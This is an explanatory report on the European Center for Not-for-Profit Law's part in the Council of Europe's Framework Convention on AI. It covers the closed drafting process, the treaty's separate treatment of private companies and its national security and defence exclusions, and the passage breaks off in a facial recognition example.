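# The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI

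## What part did ECNL have in the negotiations?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments negotiated it in Strasbourg from 2022 to 2024, and the Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a non-governmental organisation in The Hague that works on the legal freedoms of civil society, attended the talks but had no vote. It objected above all to the treaty's weaker rules for private companies and its exclusion of national security.

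The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the European Union. It was founded in 1949 and has 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries and others such as the United Kingdom, Turkey, Switzerland and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws, so it works largely through treaties that states can choose to join. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which binds all 46 members. The European Court of Human Rights enforces it. Non-members can join some of the other treaties. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute, Hoxtell (2025) mentions the conventions on cybercrime and data protection as two that caught on outside Europe.

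A framework convention sets out general principles and duties and lets each country choose the laws to carry them out. A government first signs the treaty to show that it accepts the text and intends to join. The state becomes a Party, bound by the treaty's obligations, only when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. The Framework Convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect. A state may also file a declaration, which is a formal statement of how it will apply a provision, and this treaty requires one on private companies.

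### A seat for the Conference of INGOs

The work began in 2019 with the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which was set up to examine whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) records 129 representatives, including those of the then 47 member states, 26 internet companies and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations. All of them could speak, submit text and join the working groups, but only member states made decisions. In December 2021 CAHAI delivered a list of possible elements for a treaty. Civil society groups supported the list and spent the next two years asking governments to keep to it.

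The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in January 2022 to negotiate the treaty itself. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), divide attendees into three classes. Members are the governments of the member states, with one vote each. "Participants" have no vote and include the EU, states such as the United States, Canada and Japan, and the Council's own bodies. "Observers" also have no vote and include Israel, the internet companies and organisations such as Access Now and Human Rights Watch.

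ECNL appears in none of these lists. It took part through the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations inside the Council of Europe and had a right to a participant's seat. The Conference gave the seat to ECNL, which describes itself as the Conference's "expert representative". Francesca Fanucci, senior legal advisor at ECNL, is the only person listed under the Conference on the attendance list for the last negotiating session (Council of Europe, 2024). The Conference appears there among the Council's own institutions, some pages ahead of the other NGOs. In practice the distinction made little difference, and the official minutes call the Conference an observer, like the other NGOs.

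It is hard to say how closely ECNL's positions followed those of the Conference's members. The Conference had its own committee on human rights and AI, whose members included Reporters Without Borders and the anti-racism league LICRA. In March 2023, when the CAI had been at work for more than a year, the committee's chairman, Flam (2023), in *Report of the Committee on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, asked that the representative keep the committee informed and tell it "the positions she defends on behalf of the Conference". ECNL seems to have acted more as an expert with a mandate and a fair amount of freedom than as a representative of an agreed INGO position, although the Conference did sign several joint statements.

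According to the Council of Europe, the negotiators were its 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Another 68 representatives came from civil society, academia and industry, but not all of them attended every session. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Access Now and Human Rights Watch sent nobody to the last one.

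### States close the drafting

In its first months, the CAI let observers hear nearly everything. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the second plenary, in September 2022, describes how the chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, presented the first text, the "zero draft", chapter by chapter while delegations asked questions. The Conference of INGOs, the International Commission of Jurists and the Istanbul Bar Association also commented, and the chair and the Secretariat (the Council's staff) answered them. Observers could listen to states argue and comment during the discussion, but they could not block anything.

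The same meeting excluded ECNL from the drafting itself. The list of decisions from the Council of Europe (2022) sets up a drafting group "composed of potential Parties", meaning the EU and governments that could one day ratify. The group would prepare the text and report to the plenary.

It is disputed whether the committee actually decided this in September. The news site Euractiv, quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the United States had asked for the closed group "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". According to Euractiv, no formal decision followed, but the Secretariat recorded the proposal in the minutes as if one had. Its anonymous sources attributed this to American pressure on an institution that badly wanted the United States to sign. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation with observer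 status, gives much the same account under its own name. It writes in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the United States made the proposal, Canada and the United Kingdom supported it, and the minutes presented it as approved although the meeting had reached no consensus. The ICC was not neutral, since it had lost access along with the NGOs, but its note is a dry briefing for member companies and makes Euractiv's account of the minutes hard to dismiss. The claims about the American motive and pressure rest on Euractiv's sources.

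The question of procedure became much less important in January 2023, when the committee reconsidered its September decision. Six groups, including the Conference of INGOs, had written to the chair to ask for places in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to observe it. At the plenary they repeated the request to observe, and the Conference's representative pointed to its special status with the Council of Europe. The Council's *Meeting Report* (2023) records that four member states spoke in favour of closer observation. By the ICC's account, the United Kingdom and the EU then suggested keeping the September decision, and the other countries agreed unanimously. The United States may have initiated the exclusion, but the Europeans chose not to reverse it when they had a clear chance to do so.

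The United States and the Conference of INGOs were both participants without a vote in the CAI, but only potential Parties to the treaty could attend the drafting meetings. This rule admitted the United States and excluded the Conference of INGOs, along with the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly and Commissioner for Human Rights.

Schneider defended the arrangement. He told the plenary that the Council's practice was to involve many kinds of stakeholders, but that this had never meant opening every step of a negotiation to everybody. He added that civil society had shaped the CAHAI papers on which the zero draft drew, and that observers would go on commenting between drafting sessions. Officials whom Hoxtell interviewed gave more practical reasons, saying that a group of states would work faster and that governments would talk more frankly, since their positions had been leaking. Statewatch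 published the leaked zero draft and a leaked compilation of written comments from September 2022, which included the "initial official-level views" of the British government.

Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, one of the six groups, made the opposing case in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). They argued that the Council was wrong to follow the precedent of its cybercrime convention, a treaty for police cooperation. They considered its data protection convention much closer to an AI treaty, and civil society had taken part in modernising that one. They also argued that closed drafting conflicted with the CAI's terms of reference, a conclusion Hoxtell later reached too.

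On that last point, the text requires less than the critics suggest. It instructs the CAI to rely on "an inclusive consultation process" and, "where relevant", to strengthen the "meaningful participation of civil society in its work", but it does not guarantee anyone a place where the drafting happens. The official reasons are also incomplete. Speed does not justify refusing the request that the groups pressed in January, because silent observers would not have slowed anything down. The remaining reason, candour, is a serious one in diplomacy, and it is a politer version of the reason Euractiv had attributed to the Americans.

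### How observers took part after January 2023

The committee endorsed a working cycle that Schneider had proposed:

1. The plenary met before each drafting session, and anyone present could comment or offer wording.
2. The states and the EU then negotiated the text among themselves.
3. Within a few days the whole committee received the new wording, with the reasons for each change.
4. Observers could respond in writing, and again in person at the next plenary, where the cycle began afresh.

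Observers could therefore still propose wording to every government, but they could no longer hear which governments opposed it or suggest compromises while the states were negotiating the text. The states never reopened the drafting group to outsiders and instead consulted them in the plenaries.

ECNL and its allies kept working from outside. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* introduces a statement that the Conference of INGOs and six other organisations issued on 28 January 2023. Writing as groups "not part of the drafting group", they asked the states to take the CAHAI elements as their baseline. In February the CAI published a revised zero draft, as Switzerland had requested.

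The most pointed protest came on 4 July 2023, just before the CAI published a consolidated working draft. Civil society groups in the committee wrote to the chair and the Secretariat, and ECNL put the letter's main points online in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). ECNL also endorsed the statement in its own name, in company that ran from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom to Transparência Brasil and the Nigeria Network of NGOs. The letter "deeply" regretted that the negotiating states had shut both civil society and the Council's own participants out of the drafting group. It then called on that group to ensure, among other priorities:

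1. a binding treaty that applies across all sectors, with a broad definition of AI and no blanket exemptions (rules that remove a whole field in advance, with no case-by-case test), for example for national defence or national security;
2. mandatory, publicly accessible assessments of the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for AI systems that public bodies deploy or that otherwise present a high risk;
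3. clear guidelines and criteria for prohibiting unacceptable AI systems;
4. effective redress, independent oversight and means of enforcing the treaty.

ECNL's later case against the treaty concerned national security and private companies. The demands mention national security explicitly, but they include private companies only by implication, in the phrase about all sectors and the second demand's reference to high-risk systems.

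The CAI published its next full text in December 2023, after a second reading, and began the third in January. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the January plenary, the drafting group met informally on 17 and 18 January, the committee received the revised text and a summary of the discussion on Friday the 19th, and the plenary opened the following Tuesday. That left a weekend and a Monday for anyone who wanted to consult colleagues. Schneider asked delegations to keep to the circulated documents, make no new proposals and leave agreed passages alone. Observers could still raise major issues, and the plenary discussed national security and private actors before telling the drafting group to take its comments into account.

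According to Hoxtell's interviews, observers received drafts but had little time to comment on them meaningfully. Civil society organisations often repeated their written points aloud in plenary to make sure someone had noticed them. The drafting group's papers were classified, so representatives could not freely share them with their members for advice. This was probably especially difficult for ECNL, which held its seat on behalf of a conference of organisations. New observers could join only if the member states agreed by consensus. Companies went through the same procedure but complained less, because they saw early on that the treaty would impose few direct obligations on them.

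Hoxtell judges that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks and that outsiders had limited influence on the result. But government officials told him that civil society arguments had changed some negotiating positions and some of the wording.

The tenth plenary, from 11 to 14 March 2024, approved the text. Fanucci attended for the Conference of INGOs. At the end, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions read out a statement of concern about the draft's content and the way the CAI had examined it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy joined the statement, and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, joined it in part. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the session records that the committee "took note" of it. A day later, Equinet (2024) submitted its own observations and asked that the record mention them. It listed six omissions,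 starting with companies and national security, and conceded that the negotiations were too far along to fix them.

The draft then went to the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, which is made up of the member states' foreign ministers. The committee adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

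## Why did ECNL object to separate rules for private companies?

In ECNL's view, private companies supply most of the AI systems that affect people, so a treaty with weaker rules for companies leaves much of the problem unaddressed. The Framework Convention's rules for companies are weaker because a government must apply the whole treaty only to its own agencies and the companies working for them. For all other companies, it can apply either the treaty's rules or its own measures, which need not be laws. Critics call this choice the private-sector opt-out.

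*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) compares the convention's successive drafts. The zero draft of 2022 and its revision of early 2023 applied to AI activities "regardless of whether" public or private actors undertook them. They also gave "AI subjects", the people affected by AI, rights such as a right to human review. The draft of July 2023 dropped the phrase about private actors and most of those rights.

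### The American and European positions

The United States made clear from the beginning that it would accept binding rules only for public-sector use of AI. The officials Hoxtell interviewed attributed this mainly to domestic law. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only through existing powers such as executive orders, which mostly apply to federal agencies. The United States did accept rules for companies acting on behalf of public agencies, because Congress had already given the executive branch authority over them.

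American negotiators therefore proposed an opt-in, under which companies would stay outside the treaty unless a state chose to include them. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the idea. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) also lists Israel as a supporter.

The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, opposed leaving companies out. It argued that they could endanger human rights as much as public bodies could, and its own AI Act, then close to adoption, covered both. As a compromise, it suggested an opt-out, under which the treaty would apply to companies unless a state exempted them. Either model would have let each government decide, but the opt-out would have required a government to openly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty, whereas under the opt-in it could leave them out by doing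 nothing.

The plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024 did not settle the matter, as Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reports. According to Akin Gump, the United States and its allies threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The official minutes record no deadlock, but Stoyanova points out that the public documents do not show the positions of individual states. Outsiders' knowledge of the dispute comes from press reports and interviews.

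The Commission was in a weak negotiating position. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France, Spain and several other EU states thought broad membership was more important than an ambitious text. The AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty contained, so people in the 19 Council of Europe countries outside the EU had the most to lose.

The December 2023 draft, published before the deadlock, still contained three versions of Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2023). The final text combines parts of two of them (Council of Europe, 2024).

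| Version | Public authorities and those acting for them | Other private actors |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, Option A | The treaty applies | The treaty applies |
| December 2023, Option B | The treaty applies | Each Party takes "appropriate steps" to realise the treaty |
| December 2023, Option C | The treaty applies, and each Party takes all appropriate measures, including legislation | The treaty applies, but each Party addresses risks and impacts "progressively" |
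| Final text | Each Party applies the treaty | Each Party addresses risks and impacts, and declares whether it will apply Chapters II to VI or take "other appropriate measures" |

Only Option A would have treated the public and private sectors equally, as ECNL wanted. The final text separates them, as Option B did, and uses Option C's language about risks and impacts. It omits "progressively", which governments could have used to justify delay. It also adds the declaration, which the Commission had argued for but none of the three options included.

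### The open letter of 5 March 2024

Six days before the final negotiating session, ECNL and its allies published their *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024). They demanded that the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally and contain no blanket exemptions for national security and defence.

The DARE network, an association for human rights education that signed the letter, names four initiators: the Conference of INGOs, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, AlgorithmWatch and ECNL. They had already issued a first version during the January plenary. Müller and Vieth-Ditlmann report in *Europe’s Approach to AI regulation* that more than 30 organisations supported it, and EBU's *Civil society coalition calls for a comprehensive AI Convention* (2024) records that the European Broadcasting Union joined on 25 January. By March, AlgorithmWatch counted over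 90 organisations.

Digital rights organisations such as Access Now signed, as did Reporters Without Borders, the European Federation of Public Service Unions, an association of military trade unions, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights and groups from Peru, Lebanon and Bangladesh. Academics such as Joanna Bryson and Sandra Wachter signed as individuals. The objection therefore had support well beyond the few NGOs with seats in the CAI, though the list of signatories does not show how closely each group had followed the negotiations.

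The letter mainly argues that private companies "largely" provide the AI systems that affect people and often use them too, so a treaty that let states leave these companies out would give the companies "a blank check".

The point about companies' use of AI is stronger than the point about their supply of it. When a public authority uses a company's system, the treaty applies to that use in full, but many important decisions never involve a public authority. Credit decisions, staff recruitment, targeted advertising and the selection of online content are all common in private companies, and the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists them among the uses that could lead to human rights violations.

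The letter warned that the states might leave companies "out of scope". This was a fair description of the American proposal, but it overstated what the published draft would do, since even Option B required governments to take appropriate steps.

### What Article 3 requires

Article 3(1)(a) covers public authorities and "private actors acting on their behalf". The explanatory report interprets both terms broadly. Public authorities include every level of government, from a municipality to a supranational body, and private persons exercising official powers. Private actors acting on their behalf include companies that work under a contract with a public authority or provide public services, and the report also mentions public procurement.

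Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private actors. Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from their AI activities in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose, which is to make such activities "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". A Party can do this by applying Chapters II to VI to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain nearly all of the treaty's substance, including the principles on transparency and equality, the remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and the rules on risk management.

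According to the explanatory report, a Party that makes the second choice must do more than acknowledge the risks. It must adopt or keep some measures against them, but these may be "administrative and voluntary" and do not necessarily require new legislation. A government could presumably rely in part on a code of conduct that companies are free to ignore.

Each Party must state its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and may amend it at any time. The drafters "expect" governments that choose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves, but Article 3 does not stop a government from moving in the opposite direction.

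"Opt-out" is an accurate name for this arrangement only with respect to Chapters II to VI, which a government can decline to apply to companies and still be a Party in good standing. It still has to address the risks, and it cannot use Article 3 to reduce its other human rights obligations. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the version that went to the Parliamentary Assembly after the last session, also requires each Party to report on both halves of Article 3(1) within two years of joining, and requires independent oversight of compliance. Both duties are in Chapter VII, so they apply whichever choice a Party makes.

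The final text sets no default for the private sector and makes every Party choose, whereas an opt-in would have let governments say nothing and have no obligations there. Hoxtell's conclusion that the opt-in prevailed is therefore not quite right, though it is closer than Hoxtell's statement, in places, that the treaty "excludes" the private sector.

In *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (June 2024), ECNL complained that the negotiators had "blatantly ignored" calls to avoid "double standards" for the public and private sectors. PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly, had called the difference "a significant loophole". "Double standards" is the better description, because the treaty covers both sectors but gives governments much more specific duties for the public sector.

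### The case for letting states choose

Supporters of the choice mainly hoped it would bring in more members. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* notes that fewer states tend to ratify human rights treaties when the provisions are rigid. The concession seems to have helped attract signatures. All five governments that had reportedly threatened to stay away have signed: the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel on the first day, and Canada and Japan in February 2025.

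However, none of the five had ratified the convention by June 2026. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration. The Europeans gave up equal rules for companies largely to keep the United States involved, but it may not become a party.

The second argument for a separate rule on companies is that legal systems differ. This is a weak reason, because Article 1(2) already lets each Party carry out the whole treaty through "legislative, administrative or other measures", adjusted to the severity and probability of harm. The explanatory report even accepts industry agreements and guidance without legal force as possible measures. American negotiators did face a real difficulty, since they could not promise laws that Congress had not passed. But their difficulty seems to have been as much about promising to regulate companies at all as about the legal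 form.

Stoyanova's article contains a better defence of the compromise, although she does not present it as praise. She points out that Council of Europe treaties bind states. Unlike the AI Act, which is an EU regulation, the Framework Convention could not impose duties directly on companies, so a government has to act in between. Article 3(1)(a) follows the general international rules, under which a state is responsible for a company's conduct if it has delegated public powers to the company or directs what the company does. For other companies, the state has positive obligations, which are duties to protect people from harm by others. Under the ECHR, a state can already commit a violation by failing to prevent abuse by a private company, even if no official took part.

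On this reading, Article 3(1)(b) creates a positive obligation to regulate companies, and Stoyanova finds the two choices hard to tell apart. She has a point, because the duty to apply Chapters II to VI, the more demanding choice, is also flexible. A government that chooses it can still rely on old laws and administrative measures.

In practice, though, Chapters II to VI give courts, NGOs and other governments specific things to check, such as whether a person has somewhere to complain or whether anyone has assessed the system's risks. If a government has chosen "other appropriate measures", they can only ask whether those measures serve the treaty's general purpose, which is much harder to answer.

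The argument from positive obligations also depends on what a state has already accepted. It can rest on the ECHR and its court in Council of Europe member states, but only on domestic law and other treaties in the United States, Canada and Japan. The choice therefore offers the least additional assurance in some of the countries the negotiators created it for.

### Three declarations and a company that sells recruitment software

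Three signatories have put their choice on record, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's page on the treaty:

- Norway declared on 5 September 2024 that it "shall apply" Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- Ukraine declared on 15 May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures".
- The EU declared on 15 May 2026 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors by implementing the AI Act, and added that other EU law might contribute.

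The other 18 signatories can wait until ratification to declare their choice. Ukraine, the first government to choose other measures, is a member of the Council of Europe and was not one of the governments that had reportedly fought for the choice. Its declaration repeats the wording of Article 3 without naming any measures, which shows how little information the treaty requires.

Suppose the treaty is in force and Norway, Ukraine and an EU country are all Parties. Private employers in all three use software sold by the same company to rank job applicants. The software gives a qualified applicant a low score, and she never gets an interview.

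Norway's government must ensure that the treaty's principles and remedies apply to this case. Under the March 2024 wording, it must have measures to document relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights. Where appropriate, the applicant should get enough of this information to contest the decision, and she should be able to complain to a competent authority if the system has violated her rights. Norway must also have measures to assess and reduce the software's risks. If it already has suitable laws, it can keep them.

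Ukraine's government has to address the risks of such software, but the treaty does not require it to provide any of these things for applicants to private employers. It might pass a strict law or publish voluntary guidance. The applicant could still rely on Ukrainian law and the ECHR, as she could without the new treaty.

In the EU, the government's duties under the treaty are the same as in Norway, but the applicant's protection comes from EU law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. It mentions the rules on equal treatment at work and on data protection, both of which matter to a rejected applicant. The AI Act lists recruitment software among its high-risk uses, but it treats the public and private sectors differently. Müller and Vieth-Ditlmann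 criticised the negotiators for exempting private companies from the duty to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. They also warned that a supplier might avoid the high-risk rules by declaring that its system performs only a preparatory or narrow task.

The EU's promise also changes whenever the AI Act does, because its declaration names the Act but fixes no dates and lists no particular duties. The 2026 amendments began with a Commission proposal, the AI Omnibus, which included a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, civil society groups and experts objected that the proposal went far beyond the "technical changes" it was supposed to make. If the EU postpones or removes a duty that would have helped the applicant, the same declaration gives her less protection. The EU would still have to satisfy Chapters II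 to VI, using its equal treatment and data protection laws to fill any gap.

If the employer is instead a city council that hires the company to rank applicants on its behalf, Article 3(1)(a) applies and the three declarations make no difference. Ukraine then owes the applicant the same treaty protections that Norway and the EU would. An applicant in Kyiv therefore has a stronger claim under the treaty if she applied to the city than if she applied to a private firm, even if the software and her low score are identical.

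The boundary is less clear if the city buys a finished product and runs it itself. The treaty covers the city's use of the software because the city is a public authority. But the company may have designed and trained the system years earlier for private customers, and it is debatable whether it was then acting "on behalf" of any public body. Stoyanova expects disputes over that phrase. The explanatory report refers to procurement, which suggests that the city should at least set conditions when it buys. For the company's earlier work, however, Ukraine could probably rely on its "other appropriate measures".

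## Why did ECNL object to the national security exclusion?

ECNL objected that the Framework Convention lets governments drop its safeguards in national security work, where people investigated by an intelligence service seldom learn what its software concluded about them. Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, and Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. ECNL accepted that national security can justify restricting people's rights, but wanted governments to have to justify each restriction under the treaty.

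### Korff's opinion on defence and unexplainable AI

The convention's zero draft of June 2022 excluded AI systems "used for purposes related to national defense", and so did the revised draft of January 2023, according to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*. ECNL asked Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law at London Metropolitan University, for a legal opinion. Korff (2022), in *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments*, called the exclusion "reprehensible" and wanted it deleted.

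The exclusion had an obvious legal basis, because the Statute of the Council of Europe, its founding treaty, keeps "matters of national defence" out of the organisation's mandate. Korff replied that the Statute had never prevented the Council's human rights treaties from applying to armed forces, and that some of them explicitly cover military matters or armed conflict. If the negotiators thought the Statute required the exclusion, they would be taking a step back, since the ECHR and its court already covered such matters.

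Karolína Babická and Cristina Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, another observer in the CAI, later made the same case in more detail in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, published on the law blog Opinio Juris. They accept that the Council has no say over military spending, weapons, alliances or the conduct of operations. But the Statute also gives it the task of protecting human rights, and Article 15 of the ECHR lets states suspend some rights in wartime. That provision would be pointless if the ECHR did not apply to war.

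Korff was right that the Statute did not require the negotiators to leave defence out. But "retreat" is too strong a word, because leaving defence out of a new treaty does not weaken existing ones.

Korff's second argument relied on a 2022 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about a directive under which governments screen airline passengers' data. He read the judgment to mean that if nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the person concerned cannot challenge it, and the right to an effective remedy loses its essence. The court was interpreting the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but Korff expected the European Court of Human Rights to interpret Article 13 of the ECHR in the same way. Using unexplainable AI for decisions about people would then violate the ECHR, and he argued that no exception in the new treaty should permit it.

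This argument depends on a prediction about a court, and it would have done little to persuade the United States or Japan, which neither court can bind. Korff's practical proposal was easier to defend. He wanted independent experts to test such systems continuously for errors and bias, and outside scientists to have access to the results. He did not think governments should be able to withhold those results by citing national security. When ECNL presented the opinion, it warned that the exclusions under discussion would create "a largely digital rights-free zone".

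In August 2023, Francesca Fanucci of ECNL and Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, discussed the exclusion's effects on civic life. According to ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (2023), they feared that governments could take systems that the EU's AI Act was going to prohibit and "recycle" them for national security. They asked for risk and impact assessments before such systems are deployed and throughout their use.

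### The position paper of September 2023

ECNL's most careful statement of its case is a position paper it presented for the Conference of INGOs (CINGO), CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*. ECNL lists seven other CAI observers that endorsed it, among them Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) dates the appeal to 5 September, shortly before a drafting session. The argument runs as follows:

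1. Every member of the Council of Europe must ratify the ECHR, and the Council's cooperation with other countries must not undermine the ECHR's basic standards.
2. The ECHR accepts national security as a reason for restricting certain rights, but a restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.
3. National courts have some latitude in weighing security against rights, which lawyers call the margin of appreciation. It does not stretch to blanket exceptions.
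4. United Nations treaties, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), treat national security in the same way.
5. The AI treaty concerns the same rights as the ECHR, so a blanket exemption would be out of place in it.
6. Governments might answer that the ECHR would apply in any case. But it does not bind the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel or Mexico, or other outside countries that may join later.

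The Conference offered two solutions. The treaty could omit any mention of national security, so that national courts would weigh it against people's rights under the human rights treaties that bind their country. Or it could contain a limitation clause, which would allow restrictions on national security grounds if they were clearly established by law, necessary and proportionate.

The argument depends mostly on the sixth step, which proves less than the Conference needed. All five countries have ratified the ICCPR, which the first solution relies on. But only Mexico is subject to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, and the other four answer to no court like the one in Strasbourg. The UN committee that oversees the ICCPR can hear individual complaints only against states that have accepted a separate protocol, and the United States, Japan and Israel have not.

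The fourth step is also weakest for surveillance. The ECHR's article on privacy sets out the full test of law and necessity, but the ICCPR's article on privacy, which the paper does not cite, forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference. This gap helps ECNL's case, because a limitation clause in the AI treaty would have given states outside the Council of Europe a more exact test than they already had.

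The clause would have limited "the rights outlined in the Framework Convention", but by then the draft had lost most of its individual rights and consisted mainly of duties for governments. The clause would therefore have needed to specify which of those duties a government could restrict, and how far.

The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) already contained an alternative to the exclusion. Its article on scope excluded neither national security nor defence. Its chapter on principles allowed exceptions for these and other reasons, but only those "already permitted" under a state's domestic law and international obligations. The chair had proposed this wording, and the committee had not yet discussed it.

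### Why governments wanted the exclusion

The Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 contained four competing versions of the national security clause. Options A and A2 released a Party from applying the treaty to AI that protects "essential" national security interests, if it respected international law. Option B protected a Party's ability to take whatever measures "it determines are necessary". Option C, the closest to ECNL's clause, allowed a Party to restrict the treaty's provisions if the activities were necessary to protect essential national security interests and complied with human rights law. PACE later proposed a similar clause. A separate proposal brought back the exclusion of defence.

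The pressure for an exclusion came mainly from Europe. Hoxtell traces it to the negotiations over the AI Act, where EU governments insisted that security, intelligence and defence stay outside the Act. They relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. The Commission then received no mandate to include national security in the Council of Europe's treaty.

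American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security. They argued that any government might one day join, and that a country with a poor human rights record should not be able to do so while exempting whatever it called national security. CAIDP, an ally of ECNL, also warned that exemptions could aid authoritarian governments. The United States was ECNL's main opponent over private companies, but its position on national security was close to ECNL's. It gave way when the EU and other states would not change their position.

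The division of powers within the EU explains why the Commission could not negotiate on intelligence services, but it does not explain the position of the 27 governments, which had their own seats and votes in the CAI and could have negotiated on national security themselves. Their individual arguments are not public.

The governments' concerns are understandable. An intelligence service cannot warn the people it is watching, and few governments would want to describe its methods in a report that other Parties will read. A limitation clause would have dealt with the first problem by permitting secrecy where necessary. The second is harder, although a report can describe rules and oversight without describing operations. European governments could also argue that their services already answered to the European Court of Human Rights. That is a fair argument for Europe, but the treaty was also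 meant to work outside it.

### What Articles 3(2) and 3(4) exclude

Under the final wording in the Council of Europe's March 2024 text, a Party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This is "with the understanding that" the activities are consistent with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect the Party's democratic institutions and processes.

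It follows Option A, with two changes that favour governments. It drops the word "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". "If" would have made respect for human rights a condition of the exclusion. The new phrase could mean the same, but a government can also read it as a reminder of obligations it already has.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report partly addresses this. According to the drafters, activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of those rights and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. The exclusion applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. If a system is used for national security and other purposes, the treaty still covers the other uses. It also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, unless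 national security interests are at stake. However, the exclusion applies to private contractors as well as state agencies. The report is a non-binding aid to interpretation, and neither it nor the treaty defines "national security".

Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters took this wording from the Statute, as Korff had feared. Unlike Article 3(2), the article includes no human rights condition, although the explanatory report notes that international law still covers military AI.

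Babická and Giacomin call Article 3(2) a blanket exemption. In *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), published by the digital rights network EDRi, ECNL complained that states can exclude "all AI systems" designed, developed or deployed to protect national security. That is true of the treaty's own duties, but the ECHR, the ICCPR and domestic law still limit how intelligence services may use AI.

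| Subject | The treaty's duty for ordinary public uses | What is left for national security uses |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Keep AI activities consistent with existing obligations | The existing obligations themselves |
| Documentation | Record relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, and give it to authorised bodies | Whatever other law requires |
| Information | Where appropriate, tell affected people enough to contest a decision | Whatever other law requires |
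| Remedies | Provide effective remedies and a way to complain | Remedies under the ECHR, the ICCPR or domestic law |
| Notice | Seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI | Whatever other law requires |
| Risk assessment | Assess, monitor and reduce risks, test systems where appropriate, and consider whether to ban some uses | Whatever other law requires |

Some of these losses are small. The treaty requires remedies only "to the extent" that a Party's other international obligations do, so the exclusion removes few remedies. The duty of notice concerns people who interact with a system, such as a chatbot, so it would probably not help someone whose face a camera scans in the street.

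Documentation and risk assessment matter more because they apply before anyone complains, whereas a human rights court mostly acts after somebody knows or suspects enough to bring a case. Reading the "understanding" in Article 3(2) as a strict condition would not solve this. For the treaty to apply, a person would first have to show that the service had broken human rights law, and she might need the missing records to do so.

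### A facial recognition system changes hands

Suppose the police in a Council of Europe country that has joined the treaty use live facial recognition to find people wanted for robbery. A year later, the country's intelligence service uses the same cameras and software at a demonstration because it suspects a foreign government is behind the protest. The system wrongly identifies a demonstrator as a known foreign agent.

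The police use is ordinary law enforcement, so the treaty applies to it under both ECNL's clause and the adopted text. The government must have measures to document the system, assess its risks and let people complain.

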